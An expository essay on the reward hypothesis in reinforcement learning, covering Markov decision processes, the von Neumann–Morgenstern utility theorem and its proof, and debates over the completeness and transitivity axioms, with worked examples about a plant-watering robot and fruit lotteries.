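# The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning and its foundations in decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning

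## What the reward hypothesis claims

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much as possible of a numerical score, called the reward. The reward hypothesis is, roughly, that for any goal or purpose there is a reward such that pursuing the goal amounts to seeking the highest possible total reward on average. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, gave the hypothesis its usual wording in 2004.

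Two fields outside the core of reinforcement learning are relevant to the reward hypothesis. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, contains theorems about when numbers can represent a person's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain a person's behavior. Together they suggest an argument that a rational person's goal corresponds to some reward function, and that watching the person is a way to find it. The argument needs four premises, and people dispute all four.

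### The basic terms, with one example

Suppose a robot's only job is to look after a houseplant for its owner. The robot is the agent, which means it is the thing that acts. Its environment is the pot, the soil and the air in the room. Each time step is one day. The state is whether the soil is dry or moist that morning. The robot then takes one of two actions, watering the plant or waiting. If it waters, the soil will be moist the next morning. If it waits, dry soil stays dry, and moist soil has a one in four chance of drying out by the next morning.

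Adding a reward to this description gives a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the past affects the future only through the present. Tomorrow's soil depends on today's soil and today's action, and last week makes no further difference. In harder problems the agent sees only an observation of the state, such as a reading from an unreliable soil sensor.

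A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. For example, "Water when the soil is dry, otherwise wait" is a policy. A history is the sequence of states (or observations) and actions that occur as the agent follows its policy.

Now suppose the owner gives a reward of 2 for every day that starts with moist soil and subtracts 1 for every watering, because water costs money. This is a Markov reward, since it depends only on the latest state and action. Consider a history of four days: dry soil and watering, moist soil and waiting, moist soil and waiting again, then dry soil and watering. The rewards are −1, 2, 2 and −1. Their sum, the return, is 2.

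If the job never ends, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, so researchers often multiply later rewards by powers of a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the same four days are worth −1 + 1.8 + 1.62 − 0.729, or about 1.69. Since the soil dries out by chance, one policy can produce many histories with different returns. Researchers therefore compare policies by expected return, the average of those returns weighted by their probabilities. With these numbers, the policy with the highest expected return is the simple one above, which is to water when the soil is dry and otherwise wait.

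### The wording and where it comes from

Sutton's hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...", where the signal is the reward. "Goals and purposes" is ordinary language, and the rest of the sentence interprets it in technical terms.

Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a conference session with Sutton, dates the statement to 2004 and credits it to Sutton alone. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues cite both Sutton's 2004 web page and a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, and their conference slides put Sutton's and Littman's names under the statement. The statement also appears, with trivial changes, in the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022)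 reproduces the textbook's 2018 wording.

According to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the reward hypothesis was originally meant to organize thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done earlier in economics. They list it among the field's dogmas but concede that it hardly deserves the name, since its author presented it openly as a hypothesis. They object that researchers then took it as a presupposition that frames the rest of the subject, as the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a simple abstract machine can carry out any computation, frames computer science. Such presuppositions tend to escape close reading, and this one is worth reading closely.

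### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The reward hypothesis is hard to assess mostly because "goals and purposes" is ambiguous. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) correctly says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by those words. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* points out that reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" to mean either maximizing return or accomplishing something, like grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. If "goal" had only the first meaning, the hypothesis would be true by definition and of no interest.

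The hypothesis is also trivially true if a goal is just a desired policy that picks a definite action in each state without regard to the past, a case that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) consider in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. A suitable reward then always exists, because we can give +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes any other. For the plant robot, that means +1 for watering dry soil, +1 for leaving moist soil alone, and −1 otherwise. This reward works, but writing it requires already knowing what the robot should do.

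Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prefer to treat a goal as a set of rational preferences, which they regard as a very precise specification. They argue that other ways of stating goals leave things out, so they can usually be translated into preferences in more than one way. For example, "keep the plant alive" does not specify whether a lush plant with a large water bill is better than a scraggly plant with a small one. A preference relation has to compare these outcomes, because it specifies which of any two options is at least as good as the other.

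The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse: what a task is, and which signal can express a given task. The reward hypothesis answers the second question, but it is not definitely true or false until the first is answered.

Under the hypothesis, goals can be "well thought of" as reward maximization. This is weaker than claiming that they are reward maximization, since someone can have a goal without keeping a running total of reward. Bowling and colleagues give the phrase an exact meaning. On their reading, the hypothesis is true if, for every preference relation of the relevant kind, some reward and discount produce exactly the same ranking of policies as the goal. This is demanding because the reward must reproduce the whole ranking, including the order of two bad policies that nobody would choose. But any mechanism can lie behind the goal, provided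 that the two rankings agree.

Sutton's own standard may be looser. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarizes a 2016 essay in which Sutton asked whether a thermostat has a goal. Sutton's answer, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour. If "well thought of" means "usefully thought of", then the hypothesis is a recommendation that can be better or worse, and a counterexample would only show its limits. The exact reading is less flexible, but a mathematician can prove or refute it.

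The hypothesis uses expected value, so it ranks policies by their average return. Suppose one policy earns a return of 2 for certain, and another earns 0 or 5 with equal chances. The second averages 2.5, so it ranks higher, and the spread between 0 and 5 does not itself affect the ranking. A plant owner who prefers the certain return has to express that by choosing different numbers for the outcomes, because she cannot add a separate dislike of risk to the existing ones.

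With "cumulative sum", the value of a stretch of time becomes the total of the values of its moments. Bowling and colleagues read the phrase generously, so as to cover the several kinds of total in use. They score a policy over its first n steps by

Vₙ = E[ r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + … + (γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ₋₁)rₙ ],

where E stands for the expected value, rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γᵢ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on what happened at that step. If every discount is 1, this is a plain total. If every discount is the same number below 1, it is the usual discounted return. A discount of 0 cuts off everything that comes later, which suits tasks that break into separate attempts, such as games of chess. One policy counts as at least as good as another if there is some length beyond which its score is never the lower of the two. That last clause lets them compare policies for jobs with no final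 day, where the total may never settle down.

"Received scalar signal" contains two restrictions. "Scalar" means a single number, so the robot does not get one figure for the health of the plant and another for the water bill, with the trade-off between them left open. "Received" means that the number reaches the agent from somewhere, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. They call goals subjective if the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, and objective if someone outside supplies it. "Objective" here does not imply that the goals are correct. The outsider may see more than the agent does. For example, an owner who looks at the leaves every evening can send the robot a number that reflects their colour, even if the robot has only a soil sensor.

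### Claims that people confuse with it

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a thesis that is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, because the names are similar and Sutton was one of the paper's four authors. This thesis is about intelligence. It holds that the general objective of maximizing reward is enough to produce most if not all of the varied abilities that animals and machines show. Another possible explanation is that each ability has its own goal, so that perception, say, comes from the goal of recognizing objects, and language from a combination of goals such as parsing sentences and analysing sentiment.

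Sutton's 2004 hypothesis is about what rewards can express, while the 2021 thesis of Silver and colleagues is about what the pursuit of reward can produce. A person could accept either and reject the other. Every goal might correspond to some reward even if no feasible amount of reward-seeking would ever produce language, and a simple reward in a rich enough world might produce a very intelligent agent even if some human purposes fit no reward. In both claims, reward is a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, shows from their text that they meant a scalar and regarded methods with several objectives as solutions for special cases.

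The reward hypothesis is about specifying a goal, which means determining which policies count as better than others. Nothing in Sutton's sentence implies that trained agents come to want reward. What training leaves inside an agent depends on the training process. The plant robot's best policy, for example, is a one-line rule about dry soil. A robot that follows only that rule scores as well as any robot can, but it has no representation of reward and therefore no desire for it. Some other system might come to pursue its own reward signal, but we would have to study that system to find out.

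The hypothesis claims that a reward function exists, but not that it is easy to write or even that anyone can find it. In a lecture, *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) give the example of chess. The natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A designer who wants to help the agent might add 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen, but these additions can change which play is optimal, and an agent might earn more reward by capturing pieces than by winning.

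Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward from a preference relation that meets their conditions. The algorithm takes the preference relation as input, so someone must first supply a complete and consistent ranking of possible futures, which is harder than constructing a reward from it.

### What follows if McCarthy was right about intelligence

In 1998 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." If the reward hypothesis is right and every goal amounts to maximizing some reward, then by this definition intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximize rewards. Bowling and colleagues conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence. They add, more tentatively, that it might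 also be necessary, because any system able to achieve every kind of goal would have to maximize expected cumulative reward, at least implicitly.

Sutton appears comfortable with this line of thought. In a conversation on AIhub, a questioner suggested that an agent trying to maximize reward in some general context will become generally intelligent. Sutton called this "not unfair", then offered McCarthy's definition as the simpler account.

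The inference is valid, but "solving reinforcement learning" here means being able to maximize any reward in any environment, which is a very demanding requirement. We can't infer from the conclusion how hard the problem is or which reward anyone should choose. The conclusion also depends on the reward hypothesis. If some goals correspond to no reward, a perfect reward-maximizer would be unable to achieve them, and by McCarthy's definition it would lack part of intelligence.

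McCarthy's definition can also be used to test what "goal" ought to mean. The easy victory described earlier depends on defining a goal as a desired policy. Bowling and colleagues object that this leaves almost nothing for the computational part of intelligence to do, because the goal already lists the correct actions and the agent only has to carry them out or write them in another form. They prefer goals that come before any facts about the environment. For example, the owner wants a healthy plant and a modest water bill. The agent has to work out that this calls for watering on dry mornings, which takes some intelligence, if only a little.

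### The argument for one principal

In practice, the goal usually belongs to a person and the reward goes to a machine. The principal is the one person whose goals the system exists to serve, such as the plant's owner. Many papers use the term "designer" instead. Assuming a single principal avoids the difficulties of combining several people's wishes, so it is the most favourable case for the reward hypothesis.

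Here is the argument that a reward can capture what the principal wants, and that a machine can find out which reward it is.

1. The principal's goal is a preference relation over histories. What the owner wants from the robot comes down to which sequences of days she would rather have. Since the robot's actions have uncertain results, her ranking has to cover lotteries as well, that is, probability distributions over histories. She must be able to compare a certain week of moist soil with an even chance of a perfect week or a dead plant. And the ranking does not depend on what the robot's environment makes possible. It may include histories that will never occur.

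2. This preference relation obeys the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Her preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity). If she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion (independence). And for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one (continuity). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person meets these conditions exactly when there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to histories whose expected values rank the lotteries as she does.

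3. The utility of a history splits into a sum of Markov rewards. Utility belongs to whole histories, such as an entire month of plant care. The premise is that this one number equals the rewards of the separate days added together, with discounts where they apply, and that each day's reward depends on that day alone. Discounting aside, a moist Wednesday adds the same amount whatever the soil was like on Tuesday. Bowling and colleagues capture what this requires in a fifth axiom, which they add to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

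4. The machine can learn this reward from the principal's behaviour. The owner need not write the numbers down. The robot could watch her look after the plant herself for a few months and infer what she must care about, given what she does. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Abel and Herrmann define by its input and output: an environment and some behaviour go in, and a reward function that explains the behaviour comes out. The premise asks for more than an explanation, though. The reward that comes out has to be hers, or close enough to hers that a robot which maximizes it will do what she wants.

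If all four premises are true, a machine could observe one person, infer a reward, maximize it, and so serve that person's goal as well as its abilities allow. The premises can fail separately, with different results. Suppose the owner's preferences have a utility function that does not split into daily rewards, because she minds only two dry days in a row. The function still represents her goal numerically, but the robot would need some memory of yesterday for a daily reward to reflect it. Suppose instead that the right daily reward exists but her behaviour fits a dozen others equally well. Then the reward hypothesis is true of her, but the robot cannot tell from her behaviour which reward is the right one.

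## From preferences over lotteries to a utility function

The second premise of the argument for one principal depends on von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 utility theorem. The theorem is surprisingly strong because it derives a numerical utility function from preferences, which are only comparisons.

### Why a ranking of sure outcomes is not enough

Suppose a person likes chocolate best, then apples, then bananas. She has to choose between an apple for certain and a coin flip that gives her chocolate on heads and a banana on tails. Her ranking of the three foods does not settle the choice, because it does not show how much she prefers chocolate to an apple or an apple to a banana. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* identifies this as the basic problem with preferences over outcomes.

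Attaching numbers to the foods is not enough to settle whether she prefers the apple or the coin flip. The scores 1, 0.7 and 0 fit her ranking, but so do 1, 0.3 and 0. The coin flip averages 0.5 either way, so the apple scores higher than the coin flip on the first set and lower on the second. We need to know more about her to choose between the two sets of scores.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for that fact in her preferences over lotteries. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* describes their great insight as starting with these preferences and then deducing the preferences over outcomes. This works because getting an apple for sure is a lottery that gives an apple with probability 1. A ranking of lotteries therefore includes her ranking of the three foods, as well as her choice between the apple and every possible gamble on chocolate and banana. Those choices show how far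 up the apple lies between the other two.

### The axioms and the theorem

A ≿ B means that she considers lottery A at least as good as lottery B, A ∼ B that she is indifferent between them, and A ≻ B that she strictly prefers A. For a probability p, pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. Bowling and colleagues use the following version of the axioms, for all lotteries A, B and C.

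- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then there is a p between 0 and 1 (inclusive) such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.

Completeness allows indifference, such as liking apples and bananas equally, but it rules out finding two options impossible to compare, as someone might with justice and mercy. Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle.

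Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence requires someone who prefers an apple to a banana to prefer the apple coin, however likely heads is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer a reason. Suppose the coin has already landed but she has not seen it. If it landed tails, she gets chocolate whichever coin she chooses, and if it landed heads, she does better with the apple coin.

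The restriction on p matters because if the coins always land tails, both lotteries give chocolate, and she is indifferent between them even though she prefers apples to bananas. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state the axiom without excluding this case. Taken literally, their version would force her to be indifferent between all lotteries, so the axiom should be worded as above.

The p in the continuity axiom is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between the two options. Because such a p always exists, any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough.

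Now for the theorem. A preference relation over lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that

A ≿ B if and only if E_A[u] ≥ E_B[u].

Here E_A[u] is the expected utility of A, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any other function v whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form v = a·u + b, where a > 0 and b is any real number.

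Because of the "if and only if", no utility function ranks lotteries as the principal does if her preferences violate even one axiom. Critics of the reward hypothesis therefore challenge the axioms.

### A utility function built by hand

To find the utilities of the three foods, we first give chocolate, the best outcome, a utility of 1 and the banana, the worst, a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, apart from their order. We then look for the gamble between chocolate and a banana that she finds exactly as good as an apple. If she is indifferent when the chance of chocolate is 0.7, the apple gets a utility of 0.7.

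The even gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the apple's 0.7, so she should take the apple. Her ranking alone was not enough to settle this choice. We can use the same utilities to compare lotteries she has never thought about. For example, an even chance of an apple or a banana has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so she should prefer a 0.4 chance of chocolate (otherwise a banana), which has an expected utility of 0.4.

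We only had to ask her about one break-even point to predict her choices between infinitely many lotteries over three foods, because the axioms determine the rest. So we didn't assume what we wanted to know, even though we predicted her choices between gambles by asking her about gambles.

The uniqueness result allows us to replace each utility u by 10 + 20u, for example. Chocolate is then worth 30, the apple 24 and the banana 10. The even gamble is worth 20, so the apple is still better. The break-even chance is still 0.7, because 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24. But the ratio of the apple's utility to the chocolate's changes from 0.7 to 0.8, so we can't conclude from either scale that an apple is some percentage as good as chocolate.

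Other changes of scale can misrepresent her preferences. If we square the original utilities, chocolate stays at 1 and the banana at 0, but the apple falls to 0.49. The three foods keep their order, but the even gamble, at 0.5, now ranks above the apple, even though she prefers the apple. So the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order.

### Why the construction always works

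The general proof builds utilities in the same way as the fruit example. Suppose first that there are finitely many outcomes. By completeness and transitivity, some outcome b is at least as good as every other, and some outcome w is at least as bad as every other. If b ∼ w, she is indifferent between everything, and we can give every outcome the same utility. So suppose b ≻ w.

The next step is to show that a higher chance of b is always better. Let G be a gamble that gives b with probability α and otherwise w. G replaces part of a certain w with b, so by independence it is better than getting w for certain. Now take a smaller probability β. A gamble that gives b with probability β and otherwise w is the same as a lottery that gives G with probability β/α and otherwise w. This lottery replaces part of G with w, which is worse than G, so by independence the lottery is also worse than G.

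Continuity guarantees that, for each outcome x, some gamble between b and w is exactly as good to her as x. There is only one such gamble, because she strictly prefers a higher chance of b to a lower one. Let u(x) be the chance of b in that gamble.

Finally, independence guarantees that she is indifferent between any lottery and the one we get by replacing each outcome with its break-even gamble. In the fruit example, an even chance of an apple or a banana becomes an even chance of "chocolate with probability 0.7" or a banana, which is a 0.35 chance of chocolate. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between b and w, and the chance of b is the lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers higher chances of b, she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

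The function u is unique up to a positive affine change. If v also represents her preferences, then v must give x the same value as x's break-even gamble, so v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w). This rearranges to v(x) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))·u(x).

The other direction of the theorem is easier to prove. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by expected utility. Her ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. Mixing C into both A and B multiplies their expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each, so their order stays the same, as independence requires. Continuity holds because a weighted average of a high number and a low number can take any value in between.

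There are infinitely many histories if they can have any finite length, so there may be no best or worst one. We can instead pick any two outcomes that she does not consider equally good, give the better one utility 1 and the worse one utility 0, and extend the scale past them. Suppose she likes mangoes more than chocolate, and finds chocolate as good as a 0.8 chance of a mango (otherwise a banana). Then 0.8 times the mango's utility must equal chocolate's utility of 1, so the mango's utility is 1.25.

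### What machine-checked proofs add

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalized the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A later edition of the proof document, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026), establishes both directions of the "if and only if" for finitely many outcomes, with lemmas in roughly the order of the sketch above. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean 4, also for finitely many outcomes. Its main addition is a proof that the utility function is unique up to a positive affine change.

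The continuity axiom that Li prints is too strong. Instead of a break-even point, it requires that whenever A ≿ B ≿ C and A ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is strictly better than B and some other mixture is strictly worse. If B is A itself, some mixture of A and C must be strictly better than A, even though C is worse than A. One of Li's lemmas, which follows from independence, rules this out. So nobody who strictly prefers one lottery to another can satisfy the printed axioms, and the printed theorem applies only to people who are indifferent between all lotteries. Imposing the condition only when A ≻ B ≻ C fixes the problem. The theorem itself is not in doubt, because Parsert and Kaliszyk use the usual continuity axiom.

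A proof assistant can accept a proof from axioms like these, because every step from them to the conclusion can still be valid. Li tests the axioms on preferences that come from a utility function, but the printed code tests only independence. The same test on continuity would have failed, exposing the problem. Li also promises executable procedures for extracting utilities from preferences, but the printed function is a placeholder that assigns 0 to every outcome.

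Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, study a related family of theorems about when preferences over options with several attributes correspond to a sum of utilities, one for each attribute. They warn that a clean report from Lean does not mean that a theorem has no assumptions. At one stage they had themselves written a condition that was too strong, and they discovered the mistake when the condition failed in a simple additive model. A machine check is therefore good evidence that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether the axioms are the right ones, or are true of anybody.

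### What the utilities do and do not mean

The construction derives utilities from preferences. The apple has a utility of 0.7 because she is indifferent between it and a particular gamble, so its higher utility reflects her preference for it over the coin flip rather than causing that preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a utility function as an encoding of a preference relation, and claim only that a rational person's behaviour "could be explained as" maximizing expected utility. A person can behave this way without calculating anything, even unconsciously.

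The numbers also do not measure how much she enjoys each food. The banana's utility is 0 because we chose it as the zero point, not because she gets no pleasure from it. The apple's utility might be 0.7 because she enjoys apples nearly as much as chocolate, or because she enjoys them only half as much but dislikes gambling, and so demands a high chance of chocolate before she will give up a guaranteed apple. Both explanations fit the same break-even point, so we cannot use the theorem to tell which is correct.

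The theorem also covers only what follows if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, and it is not evidence that anyone's do. Li notes that completeness is an idealization and that some people's choices have violated independence in experiments.

### From utilities to rewards

To apply the theorem to the reward hypothesis, let the outcomes be histories. If the principal's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four axioms, then each history h has a utility u(h). Bowling and colleagues point out that we can turn this into a reward immediately. Let t be the latest transition, meaning the latest observation and action, and let h·t be the history h with t added at the end. Define the reward for t as the change in utility that it brings:

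r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If we add up these rewards along a history without discounting, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The sum is the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. Because we can shift all utilities by the same amount, we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. The return of every history then equals its utility.

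For the plant owner who minds only two dry days in a row, suppose the utility of a history falls by 1 each time a dry day follows another dry day, and nothing else affects it. Over four days, the robot finds dry soil and waters it, finds moist soil and waits, then finds dry soil and waits on both the third and fourth days. The utility is 0 after each of the first three days and −1 after the fourth, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. The soil state and the robot's action are the same on the third and fourth days, but the rewards differ because the reward also depends on the day before.

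This is enough, without a fifth axiom, to make the reward hypothesis true as Bowling and colleagues interpret it, if rewards need not be Markov. In a given environment, each policy produces a lottery over histories of n steps. The policy's expected return over those n steps is the expected utility of that lottery, so ranking policies by expected return matches the principal's preferences for every n. If she prefers one policy's lotteries to another's for all sufficiently large n, then its expected return is also higher for all those n.

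But Bowling and colleagues say that the hypothesis holds "trivially" in this case. The construction takes a utility for every history and rewrites it as a list of differences, so the reward is no simpler than the preferences we started with. The plant robot has two soil states and two actions, which makes four possible transitions, so a Markov reward for it consists of four numbers. A reward that may depend on the whole past needs a separate number for every history. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, histories of ten days, and more than a billion billion histories of thirty days. Many of these can never occur with real soil, but the principal's preferences cover them anyway.

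The four axioms do not relate these numbers to one another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that the theorem treats each history as a separate item, even when two histories differ only in how they began. In their example, an agent can reach the same state by two routes and then has two ways to continue. The axioms allow the principal to prefer one continuation after the first route and the other after the second. The agent would then have to remember which route it took to know what to do, even if the route has no effect on what can happen next.

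In the worst case, computing the reward requires remembering the entire history. The agent cannot always work out the reward from its latest observation, and Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute it at all. An outside observer with limited resources can have the same problem. For some goals, no computer program could produce the right rewards, however much memory it had, because there are more possible utility functions over infinitely many histories than there are programs. The theorem still guarantees that these goals have utility functions, since it requires only that the principal's preferences be consistent, not that anyone be able to write them down.

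## Are the four rationality axioms binding on a goal?

No utility function fits preferences that violate any of the four axioms. Abel and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who writes a Markov reward function for a goal forces the goal to obey the axioms, and that they should ask whether this is always appropriate.

A goal that violates an axiom threatens the reward hypothesis only if the principal can see the violation and still reasonably keep the goal. The violation might instead be a slip that she would correct once someone pointed it out, like a mistake in adding up a bill.

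### Completeness

The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom, since he found it hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume a person can compare every pair of options.

The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on incomparable values suggests why someone might be unable to compare two options. As Abel and colleagues report, Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. There may be no such respect in which to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with eating breakfast, but a reward function puts them all on one scale.

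A person who has to choose between two options may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. One might argue that her choices settle the matter, because she prefers an option if she reliably picks it and is indifferent if she picks at random. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives a counterexample. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what philosophers call a preferential gap. Adding the dollar is known as the small-improvement test. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same utility, and then the egg plus a dollar would have to be better than the album.

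Another defence of completeness is that it requires less than it seems to. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing the answers in advance, the plant owner can have complete preferences without holding a ranking of a million histories in her head. This answers the complaint that completeness takes too much work, but it doesn't help with the egg and the album, because the woman has compared them and still has no ranking of the two.

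If we drop completeness, we can represent her preferences with several utility functions instead of one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that under the other standard axioms, and a technical condition on the set of prizes, there is a set U of utility functions such that

A ≿ B if and only if E_A[u] ≥ E_B[u] for every u in U.

She considers A at least as good as B when every utility function in U scores A at least as high as B. Suppose U contains two functions. The first gives the egg 10 and the album 5, the second gives the egg 5 and the album 10, and both add 1 for a dollar. The egg plus a dollar then scores 11 to the album's 5 on the first function, but 6 to the album's 10 on the second. The functions still disagree, so the gap remains even with the extra dollar.

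Such theories need careful continuity conditions. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated and fixed it by strengthening its assumptions.

On the exact reading of Bowling and colleagues, the reward hypothesis fails here, because a reward must reproduce the principal's whole ranking and one number per history cannot reproduce a gap in it. But if the designer only wants the robot to avoid choosing something when the principal prefers another available option, the average of the two utility functions is enough. Whenever she strictly prefers A to B, neither function ranks B higher and at least one ranks A higher, so the average ranks A higher too. The average also ranks the egg plus a dollar (8.5) above the album (7.5), although she does not hold that preference. A reward can therefore guide action towards an incomplete goal, but only by adding preferences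 that the principal does not have.

### Money pumps

The best-known defence of the axioms is that people who violate them can be exploited by a money pump. This is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for a thing she could have kept for free, even though she knows in advance every trade she will be offered. Gustafsson tries to build a money pump for each axiom.

For transitivity, he imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

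In the traditional pump, she starts with one lump, swaps it for three, swaps that for two, and then pays a cent to swap back to one. The pump works only if she doesn't think ahead. If she does, she sees that the second swap would lead to the third and leave her with one lump and a cent less. She prefers three lumps to that, so she stops after the first swap and loses nothing.

Gustafsson's improved money pump works on people who think ahead. Such a person holds the cup with one lump and will receive up to three offers, which stop once she accepts one.

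1. Pay a cent and keep the cup.
2. Swap it for a cup with two lumps.
3. Swap it for a cup with three lumps.

She reasons backwards from the third offer, which she would accept because she prefers three lumps to one. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. So at the first offer, she is choosing between one lump at the cost of a cent and two lumps for free. She prefers one lump to two by more than a cent, so she pays, even though she could have kept her cup for free by refusing all three offers.

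Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to make these offers, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation she happens to be in. A more serious objection is that the agent could resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Gustafsson replies that at the third offer she would have to choose one lump even though she prefers three, all things considered.

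A simpler argument against cycles applies when the goal is given to a machine. If all three cups are on the table, each is worse than one of the others, so the robot has no best choice. It is hard to see why a principal would keep such a goal, and transitivity is the easiest of the four axioms to defend.

The money pump for completeness is more complicated. Suppose the woman with the preferential gap holds the egg, and a dollar or two would not close the gap. She will receive up to four offers, which again stop when she accepts one.

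1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might accept or decline. Here Gustafsson needs a further rule, that she should not pass up an option if waiting might lead to something worse and could not lead to anything better. At the third offer, waiting might leave her with the album and a dollar less, which is worse than getting the album now. It could not lead to anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between the egg at a cost of $2 and the album for free, and she might take either. At the first offer, waiting might mean paying $2 for the egg instead of $1, and it could not lead to anything she prefers to the egg at a cost of $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for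 free.

Thornley objects that she can avoid the loss without completing her preferences. She only needs a policy of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. At the fourth offer, she has already turned down the album for free, so she won't pay a dollar for it. At the second, she has already turned down the egg for $1, so she won't pay $2. Under this policy, refusing the first offer can lead only to the egg or the album, both free, so she has no reason to pay.

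Thornley also proves that this policy never makes her act against a strict preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left her with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so everything she could get by turning down A would be worse than A. She would have foreseen this and kept A.

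Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy, on which a person sticks to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He accepts that the pump for completeness would fail if rationality required her to follow this policy, but he does not think rationality requires it. By the fourth offer, the chance of a free album is gone, and he regards it as a sunk cost that should not affect what she does next.

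This reply may be right about what rationality requires, but it does little to support completeness as a condition on goals. Thornley argues against the claim that advanced AI systems must end up maximizing expected utility because they would otherwise suffer avoidable losses. A designer can program a robot to follow the policy, and the robot will then never pay for what it could have had for free or act against the principal's preferences. The drawback is that the robot has to remember what it has turned down, so its choices depend on more than the present state.

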